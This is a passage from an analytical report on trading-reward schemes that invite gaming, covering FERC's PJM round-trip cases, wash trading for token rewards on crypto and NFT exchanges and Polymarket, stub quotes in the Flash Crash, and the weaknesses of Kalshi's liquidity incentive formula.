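The investors had meanwhile raised their stake by forming a new company, Powhatan Energy Fund, for which Chen agreed to trade 20 megawatts for every one he traded for HEEP. The trade needed little skill once somebody had found it, and Gates told a colleague to keep it confidential because "just knowing about this inefficiency is our only edge." In July, without telling Gates, Chen began making the same trades for another company of his own, CU Fund, so that he would not have to share the profits.

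### Imitators, complaints and a new rule

The trade was hard to keep secret because PJM published transmission reservations. Robert Steele, another trader in the same market, told Gates by email that two others had worked it out and "couldn't resist from hitting it hard." He wrote that most had recognised it as manipulation and stayed away. Steele presented this only as his own understanding, but the model would predict imitation.

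City Power Marketing, a Florida trading firm, also took up the trade that July, after its majority owner, K. Stephen Tsingas, discovered that a competitor was trading "both sides" to collect the credit. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2015) of 2 July, the second of the commission's two decisions that year on such trading, found that City Power and Tsingas had manipulated the market. The firm made round trips, and for a time it also traded between the import and export prices for a single boundary. PJM had designed those two prices to be equal, so one trade had a price gap of zero without a reverse trade that could reveal the scheme.

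Tsingas's partner, Timothy Jurco, then worried that PJM's market monitor, an independent firm that watches for abuse, would seize on the equal-price trades. City Power replaced them with one-way trades between two points whose prices differed, though in most hours by less than the cost of trading. Tsingas wrote that there was "nothing fishy" about these. The partners called all three kinds of trade "Loss Trades." FERC ordered City Power to pay a $14 million penalty and Tsingas $1 million, and required them to repay $1,278,358. It also found that City Power had falsely told investigators that it had no relevant instant messages.

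The public reservations attracted complaints as well as imitators. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (29 May 2015), which concerns Chen, his two companies and Powhatan, recounts that a market participant contacted PJM on 23 July 2010 about unusually large reservations. The participant wondered whether somebody was trying to stop others from buying transmission. A similar complaint followed five days later. PJM investigated and found companies submitting large trades in opposite directions between the same two points. In July alone, Chen requested almost 9 million MWh for the three funds, about 44 times the average for a company. The market monitor telephoned him on 2 August, and he agreed to stop.

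On 18 August, PJM proposed to drop the requirement that up-to-congestion trades reserve paid transmission, which would make them ineligible for the surplus. FERC approved the change on 17 September. The market monitor had suggested capping the credit at what the trader had paid for transmission. Either change would have made a round trip unprofitable. PJM's change also ended the public record of reservations for these trades. Steele welcomed this because it would stop rivals from copying one another, but the same record had let other members see that something was wrong.

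In its May decision, FERC found that all four respondents had committed fraud. The amounts were as follows:

| Respondent | Penalty | Repayment of profits, before interest |
|---|---|---|
| Powhatan | $16,800,000 | $3,465,108 |
| CU Fund | $10,080,000 | $1,080,576 |
| HEEP Fund | $1,920,000 | $173,100 |
| Chen personally | $1,000,000 | none |

By the staff's count, the round trips had earned about $10.1 million in credits. FERC ordered the companies to repay a total of $4.7 million in profits, so more than half of the credits had been spent on making trades that cancelled each other out. Because the surplus was fixed, the whole $10.1 million came out of other members' shares, and repaying only the traders' profits would have covered less than half of that loss. More than 20 members lost over $100,000 each. Appalachian Power lost the most, about $1.45 million, and Dominion Virginia Power lost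 about $1.15 million.

Members may also have lost access to transmission capacity. The round trips took up more than 10% of all day-ahead transmission reservations in PJM during those two months, and other companies could not reserve that capacity until PJM released it in the real-time market. FERC did not put a dollar figure on any resulting loss.

### The loophole defence

Powhatan and Chen agreed that they had collected the credits and did not claim that they would have made the trades otherwise, but they denied that this was fraud.

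PJM's tariff, the rulebook that FERC approves, did not forbid opposite trades between the same two points. It also directed PJM to share the surplus among trades that had paid for transmission, as Chen's had. Powhatan's lawyers called the use of loopholes a "time-honored tradition" and argued that traders who exploit them help rule makers by exposing inefficiencies. Chen's lawyers said the case was not about a loophole, but agreed that exploiting one would be legal. Both legal teams pointed out that FERC had approved the formula without excluding round trips. They argued that if the regulator had considered the danger and prohibited nothing, traders had no fair notice that it would later treat the practice as fraud.

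They also argued that they had hidden nothing. Chen made no false statements, and PJM could see every trade and who had made it. Making a trade for the sake of a payment attached to it is not unusual either. Wind farms sometimes pay buyers to take their electricity because they earn a tax credit for producing it. FERC had also cleared a plan by a group of Idaho wind farms to sell electricity bundled with renewable energy certificates and immediately buy back the electricity alone.

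FERC replied that "an entity need not violate a tariff, rule or regulation to commit fraud." No rulebook can list every scheme in advance, so the commission's ban on manipulation covers any action intended to impair a well-functioning market. FERC held that this includes diverting payments that a tariff allots to others. In its view, approving a formula for sharing money did not mean approving every way of trading to exploit it. FERC had also explicitly prohibited wash trades for years before 2010, and it found that the round trips were wash trades. Its staff had called them only the functional equivalent of wash trades.

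FERC said the Idaho wind farms differed from Chen because they already owned the certificates they wanted to sell and had asked for a ruling before acting. Gates had suggested in March 2010 that Chen consult a law firm, FERC or PJM about whether they might have to return the credits, but according to the staff, nobody did. By June, Gates and his colleagues were calling the trade a loophole in their emails, and Gates wrote that others "should drive a truck through" it.

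The respondents also argued that the trades carried risk. An up-to-congestion bid included a maximum price, which PJM limited to $50 per MWh. If the day-ahead gap rose above the trader's maximum, one half of a round trip would fail while the other went through, leaving a real and possibly very profitable position. Chen's lawyers said that he had hoped for such a "home run," and that he sometimes bid only $35, which made a home run more likely. They calculated that in the extreme cold of January 2014, one half would have failed on each of the five routes he used.

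The evidence from 2010 does not support this account. Neither half of a trade failed in about 12,000 round trips. Chen's bids would have exceeded the day-ahead gap on his routes in every hour of the preceding year, so a bid of $35 was in practice as safe as one of $50. He testified that he had tried to reduce the chance of a failure, and Gates understood that one could be catastrophic. No email from the time mentions a home run. FERC accepted that some risk remained, but held that a trade can still be a wash trade if its risk is too small to matter in practice.

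Finally, Powhatan argued that the trades had harmed nobody, since no member had a right to any particular share of the surplus. FERC answered that once the formula was in the tariff, members were entitled to whatever it would have given them without the sham trades. This seems right, because although PJM could have divided the money in many ways before 2009, it had adopted a specific formula by 2010.

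The argument about deception is harder to dismiss. FERC conceded that Chen might have entered his trades accurately. It objected that he falsely appeared to be betting on prices, because he submitted the two halves as separate bids with nothing to show that they belonged together. But PJM's software did not use a trader's reasons to calculate the credit. If deception requires a false answer to a question, Chen did not deceive PJM, because PJM had not asked why he was trading. FERC had a stronger case for calling the trades wash trades, since that depends on how the two halves fitted together and not only on what Chen intended.

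City Power's last set of trades ran in one direction between places with different prices, with no offsetting second half, and FERC did not call them wash trades. To argue that they were fraudulent, FERC relied heavily on the partners' messages about why they were making them. The loophole defence is strongest for these trades, because another trader could have placed the same orders honestly, as a poor bet. A later section considers the separate question of whether exploiting a loophole counts as specification gaming.

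FERC's decision could not settle the matter alone, because Chen and Powhatan had chosen a procedure in which the commission sets a penalty and must then sue in federal district court if it is not paid. Nine days before the May decision, a federal court in California had given FERC an encouraging precedent by rejecting Barclays' argument, in a different electricity case, that open-market trades with willing counterparties cannot be manipulation. But Chen settled in 2021 and Powhatan went into bankruptcy, so no court finally decided whether their round trips were fraud or a lawful use of a badly designed rule.

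## Tokens paid for trading volume on crypto and NFT exchanges

PJM's round-trip traders collected money that would otherwise have gone to other members. A crypto exchange can instead fund rewards with tokens that it creates itself. The cost then falls on whoever buys the tokens from the traders, and on existing holders if the extra supply lowers the price.

Suppose an exchange hands out a million new tokens a day to traders in proportion to their volume, and each token sells for $4. If trading costs 2% in fees and anyone can join, the pool model in the previous section implies that volume will rise to $200 million a day. The exchange then collects $4 million a day in fees, which equals the value of the tokens. It has in effect sold its tokens for cash, and the trading also makes its market look very busy.

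If the token falls to $2, the same rule supports only $100 million of volume. The token may well fall if volume does, since many buyers value it as a stake in the exchange's business. Volume and token price therefore support each other until one of them falls, whereas in PJM the size of the pool did not depend on how much the traders traded.

Extra accounts are also much easier to get on many crypto platforms, where anyone can open one in moments without giving a name. Gu had to borrow his from people he knew. A second account lets a trader take both sides of a trade, and outsiders can't easily tell that the two accounts have the same owner. Splitting trades among several accounts doesn't by itself earn a trader more from a pool shared strictly by volume.

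### FCoin and trade mining

Zhang Jian, a former chief technology officer of the crypto exchange Huobi, launched FCoin in May 2018. Its reward scheme was called "trans-fee mining", or trade mining, after the process by which computers earn new bitcoin. According to CoinDesk's *FCoin Crypto Exchange Draws Fire for Controversial Business Model*, FCoin set aside 51% of its 10 billion FT tokens for people who traded on the exchange. FCoin and its investors held the rest.

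A trader who paid $100 in fees, in bitcoin or ether, received FT worth $100, so an ordinary customer traded for free as long as FT kept its value. FCoin also took 80% of each day's fee income and paid it in bitcoin to people who had held their FT throughout the day. Someone who traded with himself paid the fees on both sides, got both back in FT, and ended with his original position, so he had in effect bought FT with the fees.

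The weakness is that traders who pay fees purely to obtain FT get back less in dividends, as a group, than they paid. If they pay $1 million in fees, they receive at most $800,000 in dividends, and less if FCoin's investors share in the payout. They can recover the remaining $200,000 or more only by selling FT to somebody else. That buyer would want FT for its future dividends, which depend on people continuing to pay fees.

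Changpeng Zhao, founder of the rival exchange Binance, asked of such a system, "in the long run, who would be that stupid to keep making trades?" He also called trade mining another form of initial coin offering (a sale of new tokens to the public). Zhao had an interest in discrediting a competitor, but the arithmetic of a self-trade supports his comparison to a coin offering.

For a few weeks the scheme attracted enormous volume. A Chinese data service showed more than $5.6 billion of trading on FCoin in 24 hours, which according to CoinDesk exceeded the combined volume of the ten largest exchanges on the ranking site CoinMarketCap. Chinese media asked whether bots were producing fake trades to collect FT. Zhang said all the trades were authentic. CoinDesk cited no measurement either way, so wash trading on FCoin remains an allegation, though a plausible one given the payment rule. By the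 time of CoinDesk's report, FT had dropped 65% from its high of $1.25 on 13 June.

An exchange that pays tokens for trading volume may not mind sham volume. Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, tested 2019 trading records from 29 crypto exchanges and estimated that wash trades made up over 70% of reported volume on the unregulated ones. Inflation on that scale moved an exchange up 46 places in CoinMarketCap's ranking. They suspected the exchanges themselves of fabricating trades, so their estimate does not measure reward farming. But an exchange might welcome traders who inflate its volume, since higher volume improves its ranking. In that case the sham volume misleads customers and token buyers who take the figure seriously, and it is less clear that anyone has gamed the exchange.

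FCoin stopped trading and withdrawals in February 2020. *Trans-Fee Mining Bubble Finally Popped as FCoin Goes Bankrupt* (Abdel-Qader, 2020) reported that the exchange was short 7,000 to 13,000 bitcoin, worth up to $130 million. Zhang explained the shortfall in a statement reprinted in Crowdfund Insider's *Oops. Data Error Causes Up to $125 Million Bitcoin Loss*. He wrote that in mid-2018, when daily dividends reached up to 6,000 bitcoin, FCoin's overworked staff had credited some users with too much FT and too many dividends. The exchange had no proper financial system for its first year. He put the initial loss at $10 million to $20 million, which FCoin could afford.

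Zhang blamed what happened next on the price of FT, which had risen a hundredfold within a week or two and then fallen by about 95%. Angry holders demanded that he do something, so he spent his entire income from the exchange on buying FT back and persuaded colleagues to do the same. FCoin had issued some of that FT by mistake, and buying it back turned a bookkeeping error into a loss of real bitcoin. The subsidy had cost nothing to issue, but it became very expensive once the people running the exchange felt obliged to support the token's price.

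This account comes from the founder, who was responsible for the failure. It presents his motives favorably and doesn't mention wash traders as a cause. If it is accurate, wash traders did not drain FCoin's funds directly. The payment rule would have contributed by creating daily payouts too large for the staff to check and a large group of token holders whose returns depended on the price.

### LooksRare's daily pool

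LooksRare, an NFT marketplace that opened in January 2022, used a simpler rule. Each day it divided a fixed number of its LOOKS tokens among traders in proportion to their trading volume that day. This worked like the reward pool in the previous section, except that the pool's dollar value moved with the price of LOOKS.

NFTs made the rule unusually easy to exploit. Each NFT is unique, so two accounts with the same owner can pass one back and forth at any price they like, and few outsiders will step in and pay hundreds of ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, which recorded these sales). The owner can reuse the same money for every sale, minus fees. In futures, by contrast, a wash trader who strays far from the market price will probably trade with an outsider by accident.

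*A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2023) describes a pair of accounts that sold one NFT to each other eight times on LooksRare in under an hour, for a total of 5,734 ether. The pair paid LooksRare's 2% fee, which came to 114.65 ether, and 0.356 ether in gas, the charge for using the blockchain. Gas depends on the number and complexity of transactions and hardly at all on the price of the NFT. The accounts then claimed 388,641 LOOKS tokens.

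| | Dollars, at the time of the claim |
|---|---|
| Value of the LOOKS tokens | $1,492,641 |
| LooksRare's fees and gas | about −$387,900 |
| Net gain | about $1,104,700 |

Each dollar of volume earned about 7.7 cents in tokens and cost 2 cents. Under the pool model, total volume could have nearly quadrupled at that token price before wash trading stopped being profitable.

The other possible cost was a royalty. Many NFT creators collect a percentage of every resale, and a 5% royalty would have raised the cost of each trade from 2% to 7%, leaving the pair in the example with very little. Wash traders therefore had good reason to pick collections without royalties. Three such collections, Meebits, Terraforms and Loot, accounted for 88% of the wash volume that La Morgia and colleagues found on LooksRare. Meebits alone accounted for $2.11 billion, more than half of everything traded on the marketplace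 in the period.

*The Dark Side of NFTs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a Meebit that two accounts traded for 14,700 ether and then 15,000, around 40 times its previous price. At the exchange rate in the example above, each sale was worth roughly $50 million, and LooksRare's fee on each would have been about $1 million.

### What the wash traders earned

La Morgia and colleagues collected every transfer of a standard Ethereum NFT up to 18 January 2022, covering more than 34 million NFTs. They looked for NFTs that had circulated within a closed group of accounts, then for evidence that the accounts were working together, such as a common source of funds. They counted 12,413 wash-trading operations with a total volume of $3.4 billion. Only 534 of the operations were on LooksRare, but these produced 97% of the wash volume and 85% of all volume on LooksRare. OpenSea, the largest marketplace,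 paid no tokens for trading volume. It had far more wash-trading operations than LooksRare, but they made up just 0.49% of its volume.

The researchers could compare rewards with costs for 457 operations on LooksRare. Of these, 365 (80%) made money and 92 lost it. The average gain was $1.06 million and the largest was $32.4 million, while the average loss was $3,374. An operation could lose money because the price of LOOKS fell before the trader claimed the tokens, or because so many others traded that day that each trader's share of the rewards shrank.

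These profits are probably too high. The researchers credited each operation with the first batch of tokens that its accounts claimed afterwards, although a claim could include tokens from other trades. On Rarible, a marketplace with the same reward formula, their method gives total gains of $3.3 million from only $1.2 million of wash volume, which is hard to believe. They also left royalties out of the costs and valued the tokens at their price when claimed, whether or not traders could sell at that price. Correcting these problems would lower the dollar totals and might turn some of the 365 gains into losses. It probably would not reverse the main result for LooksRare, because rewards in the worked example were almost four times the costs.

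Rarible also gave traders tokens in proportion to their volume, but wash trades were less than 3% of its volume. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain how much wash trading an exchange attracts. The amount presumably also depended on how much the token pool was worth and how many people had noticed it.

Wash traders did much worse when they had no token to collect. On marketplaces without rewards, they usually try to create a false record of rising prices and then sell the NFT to an outsider. La Morgia and colleagues found 4,126 NFTs that wash traders later sold. Before fees, 65% of these sales made a profit. After fees, 2,046 of them, or almost half, made a loss. These figures overstate how well the strategy worked, because they exclude the nearly two-thirds of operations in which the researchers found no sale to an outsider.

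In one successful case, a group of accounts raised an NFT's price on OpenSea from 0.66 to 12.5 ether and then sold it for 14.85 ether, making about $44,000. This took 64 days and required an outside buyer willing to pay the inflated price. The pair on LooksRare finished trading in under an hour and needed buyers only for LOOKS tokens, of whom there were plenty at first.

Estimates of wash trading depend heavily on which marketplace researchers study. Chen and colleagues examined 3.8 million sales from 285 popular collections on OpenSea, which had no pool of token rewards for traders to farm. They flagged wash trading worth $8.9 million, less than a fifth of the price of that single Meebit.

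### X2Y2, and what happened as the rewards shrank

Another marketplace, X2Y2, also paid tokens in proportion to daily volume but charged a much lower fee. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared X2Y2 with LooksRare using transactions from 2022 and 2023. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's totals.

| | LooksRare | X2Y2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per trade | 2% | 0.5% |
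| Daily token reward | Cut in stages | Fixed |
| Wash trades, share of transactions | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Wash trades, share of volume | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| Average wash trade | 112 ether | 6.3 ether |
| Average other trade | 1.8 ether | 0.3 ether |

Most transactions on both marketplaces looked genuine. The wash trades dominated volume because they were about 60 times the size of other trades on LooksRare and 20 times on X2Y2. A reward for the number of trades would have encouraged different behaviour, since gas fees make many tiny trades expensive.

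X2Y2 charged a quarter of LooksRare's fee, so each dollar in its reward pool could support four times as much wash trading. Yet its total volume was only about a quarter of LooksRare's. If traders on both marketplaces competed until fees had used up the rewards, X2Y2's pool was worth only about a fifteenth as much, which would explain why it attracted less trading despite the lower fee.

Niu and colleagues estimate that wash trading made up 30% of volume on Blur, which they class as having no trading rewards. So rewards can't explain all wash trading, even if they explain most of it on LooksRare. The estimates also vary with the method. Niu and colleagues found a wash share of 98.2% on LooksRare at its peak in January 2022, while La Morgia and colleagues found 85% for the part of that month they covered. Both figures come from researchers' classifications of anonymous accounts, not from regulators'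 findings against named traders.

LooksRare had planned from the start to cut its rewards in four phases over 721 days. The wash share stayed above 92% from January to April 2022, fell considerably after a large reward cut in May, and was 69.5% by January 2023. The drop is larger when measured as the ratio of wash trades to other trading, which was about $55 to $1 when the share was 98.2% and a little over $2 to $1 when it was 69.5%.

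The pool model predicts this result, but it isn't a clean test because the dollar value of the pool also depended on the price of LOOKS. Niu and colleagues did not separate the effect of fewer tokens from that of a lower price. The two are equivalent for a wash trader, but the designer can choose only the number of tokens, not the price.

### Aster and the promise of future tokens

An exchange can also reward volume before it has decided what to pay. Some exchanges score each user's activity, usually in points, and hint that the points will later convert into tokens. Others let users expect an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens to people who have used the platform. In either case, traders have to guess how much each trade will earn.

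Airdrops helped drive competition in perpetual futures, contracts that track a price and never expire. In September 2025, Aster overtook Hyperliquid, which had been the leading decentralized exchange for these contracts. According to DL News' *Aster's $100bn perp volume was 'suspicious'. But was it fake?*, a redesigned airdrop campaign had put Aster in first place. Aster's backers included YZi Labs, the family office of Zhao, who had mocked FCoin's payments seven years earlier.

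On 5 October the data service DefiLlama removed Aster's volume from its listings. The Block's *Aster's token drops 10% after DefiLlama head raises wash trading concerns* (2025) reported that DefiLlama's founder, who goes by 0xngmi, had published charts in which Aster's volume closely tracked Binance's from late the previous day, while Hyperliquid's did not. Programs that copied Binance's volume to farm the airdrop could have produced this odd pattern, but so could traders who hedged positions on one exchange with trades on the other.

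Outsiders could not tell from the data whether Aster's volume was genuine because Aster did not reveal who was making and filling orders. DL News, a sister company of DefiLlama, quoted 0xngmi as calling the volume "a bit suspicious", though he conceded that he had no data to show it was fake. All activity on Hyperliquid is public, as *Public Trader Identity* (2026) describes, so outsiders can at least look for wash trades there. Hyperliquid averaged $6.6 billion in daily volume in July 2026, 36.8% of all trading on decentralized perpetual exchanges.

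DefiLlama restored Aster's figures, with warnings, about two weeks later, according to Okoth's (2025) *DefiLlama Relists Aster Perpetual Data With Verification Gaps and Caution Warnings*. Doubts about the figures remained. Unchained, a crypto news service, reported that Aster had asked for the relisting, that 0xngmi still called the exchange "a black box", and that much of the data for September and October was missing. The charge against Aster is therefore weaker than the one against LooksRare's traders, because nobody outside the exchange has been able to count the suspected wash trades.

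Aster's token fell from about $2 to $1.80 after the delisting (Lourdesamy, 2025, *DefiLlama Delists Aster's Perp Volume Amid Suspicions of Wash Trading*) and was at 40 cents by 3 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *Aster Drops 8.82% on Binance While Long Liquidations Reach $940,000*). The exchange was still paying people to trade in September 2026, when it announced a campaign worth up to 140,000 of its tokens, according to a press release on Brave New Coin (*Aster Launches Perpetual Grid Trading 2.0*, 2026). The full amount would have been worth about $280,000 at the price before the delisting, but was worth about $56,000 in December.

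### Trading for a token that does not yet exist

Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, had no token, no published reward formula and no trading fees when researchers began to suspect large-scale farming there. If a trader thinks there is a 50% chance of an airdrop that pays $2 for every $1,000 of past volume, wash trading $1,000 has an expected reward of $1. A 2% fee would take $20, far more than the reward. Without a fee, the trader expects to profit as long as they lose less than $1 to outsiders who take one of the orders.

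In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025. They classified nearly 25% of the volume as consistent with wash trading and flagged 14% of the 1.26 million accounts that had ever traded. Some clusters contained tens of thousands of accounts, which was possible because Polymarket did not verify identities. Polymarket had blocked accounts from trading with themselves since April 2023, but an owner could still trade between two accounts.

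The estimated wash share began rising in July 2024, peaked near 60% that December, and fell below 5% by May 2025. It was back at about 20% in early October, around the time that Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, hinted again at a token. Sirolly told Fortune (2025) that peaks in wash trading were more likely to follow rumours of a token, while genuine trading followed news about the events themselves. The timing fits this only loosely, since a press report that Polymarket was exploring a token came out in September 2024, two months after the rise began (Fortune, 2024). Wash traders may also have wanted to draw attention to particular contracts, since Polymarket's home page ranked contracts by their volume over the past 24 hours.

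Other estimates differ widely. In October 2024 the crypto research firm Chaos Labs attributed about a third of the volume in Polymarket's US presidential market to likely wash trading. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) reports a median of only 0.97% across 600 markets, with a maximum of 22.2%. Its test catches accounts that trade with themselves or quickly reverse a trade with the same partner, but misses longer chains through many accounts. A median also gives tiny markets the same weight as huge ones. The low figure is presented as a lower bound, so it does not contradict the 25% estimate. That estimate is based on trading patterns, with no confirmed cases to check it against.

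Sirolly and colleagues found that the suspected clusters typically lost money on their trades, because outsiders occasionally took the other side. If these traders were farming an airdrop, they were accepting losses for a reward whose size and formula Polymarket had not yet announced. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that there would be an airdrop, but it could still decide which past trades would count. LooksRare had given up that choice by publishing its formula in advance.

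## Payments for standing quotes: meeting the letter of the obligation

The schemes described so far paid for trades, or let people hope that past trades would earn something later. An exchange can instead pay for orders waiting on its book. A firm earns nothing extra by trading with itself under such a rule, so the usual motive for wash trading disappears. But waiting orders can lose money when news breaks, so the firm has a reason to supply as little as the rule allows.

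### What each term leaves open

Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program* (2024) has the usual terms. During specified hours, a participant had to quote both a bid and an offer in certain contracts, with a maximum spread between them and a minimum size for each. Kalshi paid only participants that met every obligation. It also withheld incentives for trades within a single firm "by direct or indirect means", a phrase broad enough to cover the disguised orders that Elsasser used at CME.

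That filing gives no figures, so the table below uses figures from Kalshi's example of a firm paid $100,000 a month. Each term benefits customers but leaves the firm a cheap way to comply.

| Term | What customers get | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Both a bid and an offer | They can trade in either direction | If nothing limits the prices, bid a cent and offer at $100,000 |
| At least $5,000 on each side | Small orders fill in full | Quote $5,000 and no more, so that a $50,000 order gets a tenth of what it needs |
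| No more than 0.1% apart | A price close to the market | Quote the full 0.1%, even when other exchanges are much tighter |
| 95% of every hour | Somebody is there when they arrive | Leave for the three riskiest minutes |

The other terms are useful mainly because of the maximum gap between bid and offer. Suppose ether is worth $2,000 and a maker doesn't want to buy any. It could drop its bid to $1,900, but the 0.1% limit would force its offer down to about $1,902, and somebody would buy at that price at once.

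The period over which the exchange measures the 95% also matters. If Kalshi measured it over a 30-day month, a maker could be absent for the 36 most volatile hours. Measuring it every hour prevents that but still allows three minutes of absence, which is enough to avoid a scheduled announcement.

A maker that does the minimum in the middle two rows is supplying what the exchange agreed to buy, so calling that gaming would be harsh. In the first and last rows, however, the firm collects the payment while avoiding the situations in which customers need its quotes.

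None of the terms requires the maker to update its prices quickly. It normally has its own reason to do so, because it loses money when faster traders trade against its out-of-date quotes. A large enough monthly fee could make those losses tolerable, and this possibility is central to the dispute over Kalshi's ether futures.

### Stub quotes and the Flash Crash

Before US stock exchanges tightened their rules in December 2010, registered market makers had to keep a bid and an offer on the book during the trading day but could price them almost anywhere. Firms that did not want to trade entered stub quotes, such as a bid of one cent or an offer of $100,000, which they did not expect anyone to accept. These quotes met the obligation to quote on both sides but provided no useful liquidity.

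People did trade against stub quotes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, during the Flash Crash, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by CFTC and SEC staff published that September, describes how many firms' automated trading systems paused as prices fell. Some firms widened their quotes or offered to trade less, and others withdrew altogether. Customers' market orders, which accept whatever price is available, used up the remaining genuine bids and then executed against the stubs.

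The staff counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, sold for a cent each. The exchanges cancelled the trades that were at least 60% off.

Stub quotes set the price that selling customers received once the genuine bids had gone, though they did not start the crash. Without any quotes, these customers' orders would have gone unfilled, so the quoting duty left them worse off than an empty book would have.

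In November 2010 the SEC approved exchange rules that banned stub quotes from 6 December. Market makers had to quote within 8% of the best prices in the national market for shares covered by the new circuit breakers, which halted trading after a sharp price move. The limit was 20% near the open and close, when the circuit breakers did not apply, and 30% for shares without circuit breakers. A quote could drift a further 1.5 percentage points before the firm had to replace it.

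If the best bid for a share is $40, an 8% limit raises the lowest compliant bid from one cent to $36.80. This protects customers from a ridiculous price, but a bid of $36.80 will rarely trade on an ordinary day, so a firm can still meet its duty without offering a price that customers want. The limit also follows the best bid down, so it can't stop a fall by itself.

### Scoring quotes second by second

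A firm that meets a fixed standard gains nothing by exceeding it. An exchange can instead score every quote and divide a reward pool according to score, so that better quotes earn more. Polymarket and the derivatives exchange dYdX have published formulas of this kind. Kalshi's *August 2025 Volume and Liquidity Incentive Program* (2025) sets out another in full, for members without a market maker agreement.

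The formula applies to event contracts, which pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader can bid for "yes" or for "no". Offering to sell yes at 52 cents is the same as bidding 48 cents for no, so Kalshi treats the order book as two lists of bids.

Once in every second, at a random instant, Kalshi takes a snapshot of the book. It starts from the highest yes bid and works downwards until it has counted a target number of contracts. Every bid at the prices it has reached qualifies, and lower bids earn nothing. If the book holds too few contracts to reach the target, no yes bid qualifies. A qualifying bid scores

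*score = dᴺ × size*

where *d* is a discount factor and *N* is the number of ticks, or price steps, between that bid and the highest one. Kalshi divides each score by the total for the yes side, does the same for the no side, and adds up each trader's shares across all the snapshots.

Suppose the target is 1,000 contracts, the discount factor is 0.5, a tick is one cent, and the reward is $100 for one hour. The yes side of the book stays as follows for the whole hour, and four different traders own the bids:

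| Trader | Bid | Contracts | Ticks below the best | Score | Share of yes side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50¢ | 300 | 0 | 300 | 52.2% |
| B | 49¢ | 400 | 1 | 200 | 34.8% |
| C | 47¢ | 600 | 3 | 75 | 13.0% |
| D | 45¢ | 500 | Does not qualify | 0 | 0% |

The bids from A, B and C add up to 1,300 contracts, so the count stops before it reaches D. If the no side also has enough bids, half the reward goes to each side. Kalshi rounds payments down to the cent, so A receives $26.08, B $17.39 and C $6.52.

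The formula gives A a reason to keep the better price. If A lowered its bid to 49 cents, the best bid would be 49 cents, the other bids would lose less to the discount, and A's payment would fall to $17.64. The formula is also hard to distort with a token order. A one-contract bid at 51 cents would put every other bid a tick further from the top and halve its score, but the shares would hardly change because all those scores would fall by the same proportion.

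Random timing defeats a trader who posts an order only when a snapshot is due. The 3,600 snapshots in the hour come at unpredictable times, so a trader's expected reward depends on how long the order stays posted. Random timing does much less to stop a trader who withdraws an order when it becomes risky to keep. If A withdraws for ten seconds when news breaks, it misses about ten snapshots and loses seven cents of reward.

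A trader can also earn more by bidding for more contracts, because the formula sets no upper limit on size. C's bid qualifies in full even though the target needed only 300 of its 600 contracts. If C raised the bid to 100,000 contracts, it would score 12,500 and take 96% of the yes side's reward, or about $48. It would risk up to $47,000, but bids for 700 contracts at better prices are ahead of it in the queue. Fast software could treat the disappearance of those bids as a warning and cancel C's bid.

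The formula's most serious weakness appears when nobody else is quoting, because it measures each bid's distance from the best bid rather than from the contract's value. Suppose a contract is worth about 30 cents and its book is empty. A trader who bids one cent for 1,000 yes contracts and one cent for 1,000 no contracts has the best bid on both sides and collects the whole $100 while tying up $20. A customer could then only sell yes at one cent or buy it at 99, so these bids are effectively stub quotes.

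Competition removes this opportunity quickly. Anyone who bids two cents for 1,000 yes contracts takes the entire reward for the yes side, because the count then stops at two cents, and a third trader can do the same at three. Rivals would push the bids towards the contract's value until the reward no longer justified the risk. The formula therefore works worst in neglected markets, where few traders compete for the reward and an exchange most needs to buy liquidity.

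These weaknesses follow from the formula's arithmetic and are not allegations about anyone's trading. As a safeguard outside the formula, Kalshi's chief regulatory officer could expel participants for conduct that was abusive or inconsistent with the program's purpose, which would presumably include collecting $100 for one-cent bids.

### The disputed ether trades

Kalshi began listing perpetual futures on crypto tokens in June 2026. Trading volume exceeded $5.5 billion in the first two weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Aims to Expand Perpetual Futures After $5.5 Billion Debut* (2026). Trading was free during this period, and Kalshi planned to start charging fees late that month, as Sandmark reported in *Kalshi's Monetization of Crypto Perpetual Futures Starts This Week* (2026). In July it made trading free again for self-clearing members, which are mostly professional firms that trade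 without a broker, by refunding their perpetual futures fees in full at the end of each month.

In September Beni, a pseudonymous analyst and co-founder of the research firm Stealth Neolab, pointed out that Kalshi's ether contract had traded about $539 million in 24 hours. That was about 174 times its open interest, the total of positions still open, which was about $3.1 million.

CoinDesk then examined a $13.5 million sample of ether trades from Kalshi's public records for 17 to 20 September. Trades within $2 of $5,499 made up $7.7 million of that, or 57%, according to BigGo Finance. The pattern was similar for bitcoin, where trades of about $2,500 and $5,000 made up 54% of the sampled value.

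The Defiant's *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (2026) examined 120,000 trades and found that one repeating size accounted for nearly half of them and 63% of their dollar value, so the ether result did not depend on CoinDesk's choice of trades. The Wall Street Journal put the volume in the repeated sizes at more than $5 billion over about a month. If every trade were $5,499, that would be more than 900,000 trades, or about one every three seconds.

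A person looking at these figures might reasonably suspect that two accounts were passing the same position back and forth. That would create a great deal of volume, leave little open interest, and use whatever order size somebody had typed into a program. (The next section but one considers how much repeated trade sizes can prove.)

### Kalshi's explanation

Kalshi replied on 22 September that these were not wash trades. It said that its system blocks traders from matching with themselves, and that it bans prearranged trades between partners and monitors for them. In its account, both sides wanted the disputed trades because they disagreed about the fair price. A market maker whose prices were often wrong was trading with hundreds of separate takers, who were usually right and made money at the maker's expense. Two people making wash trades would have no reason to produce a consistent winner.

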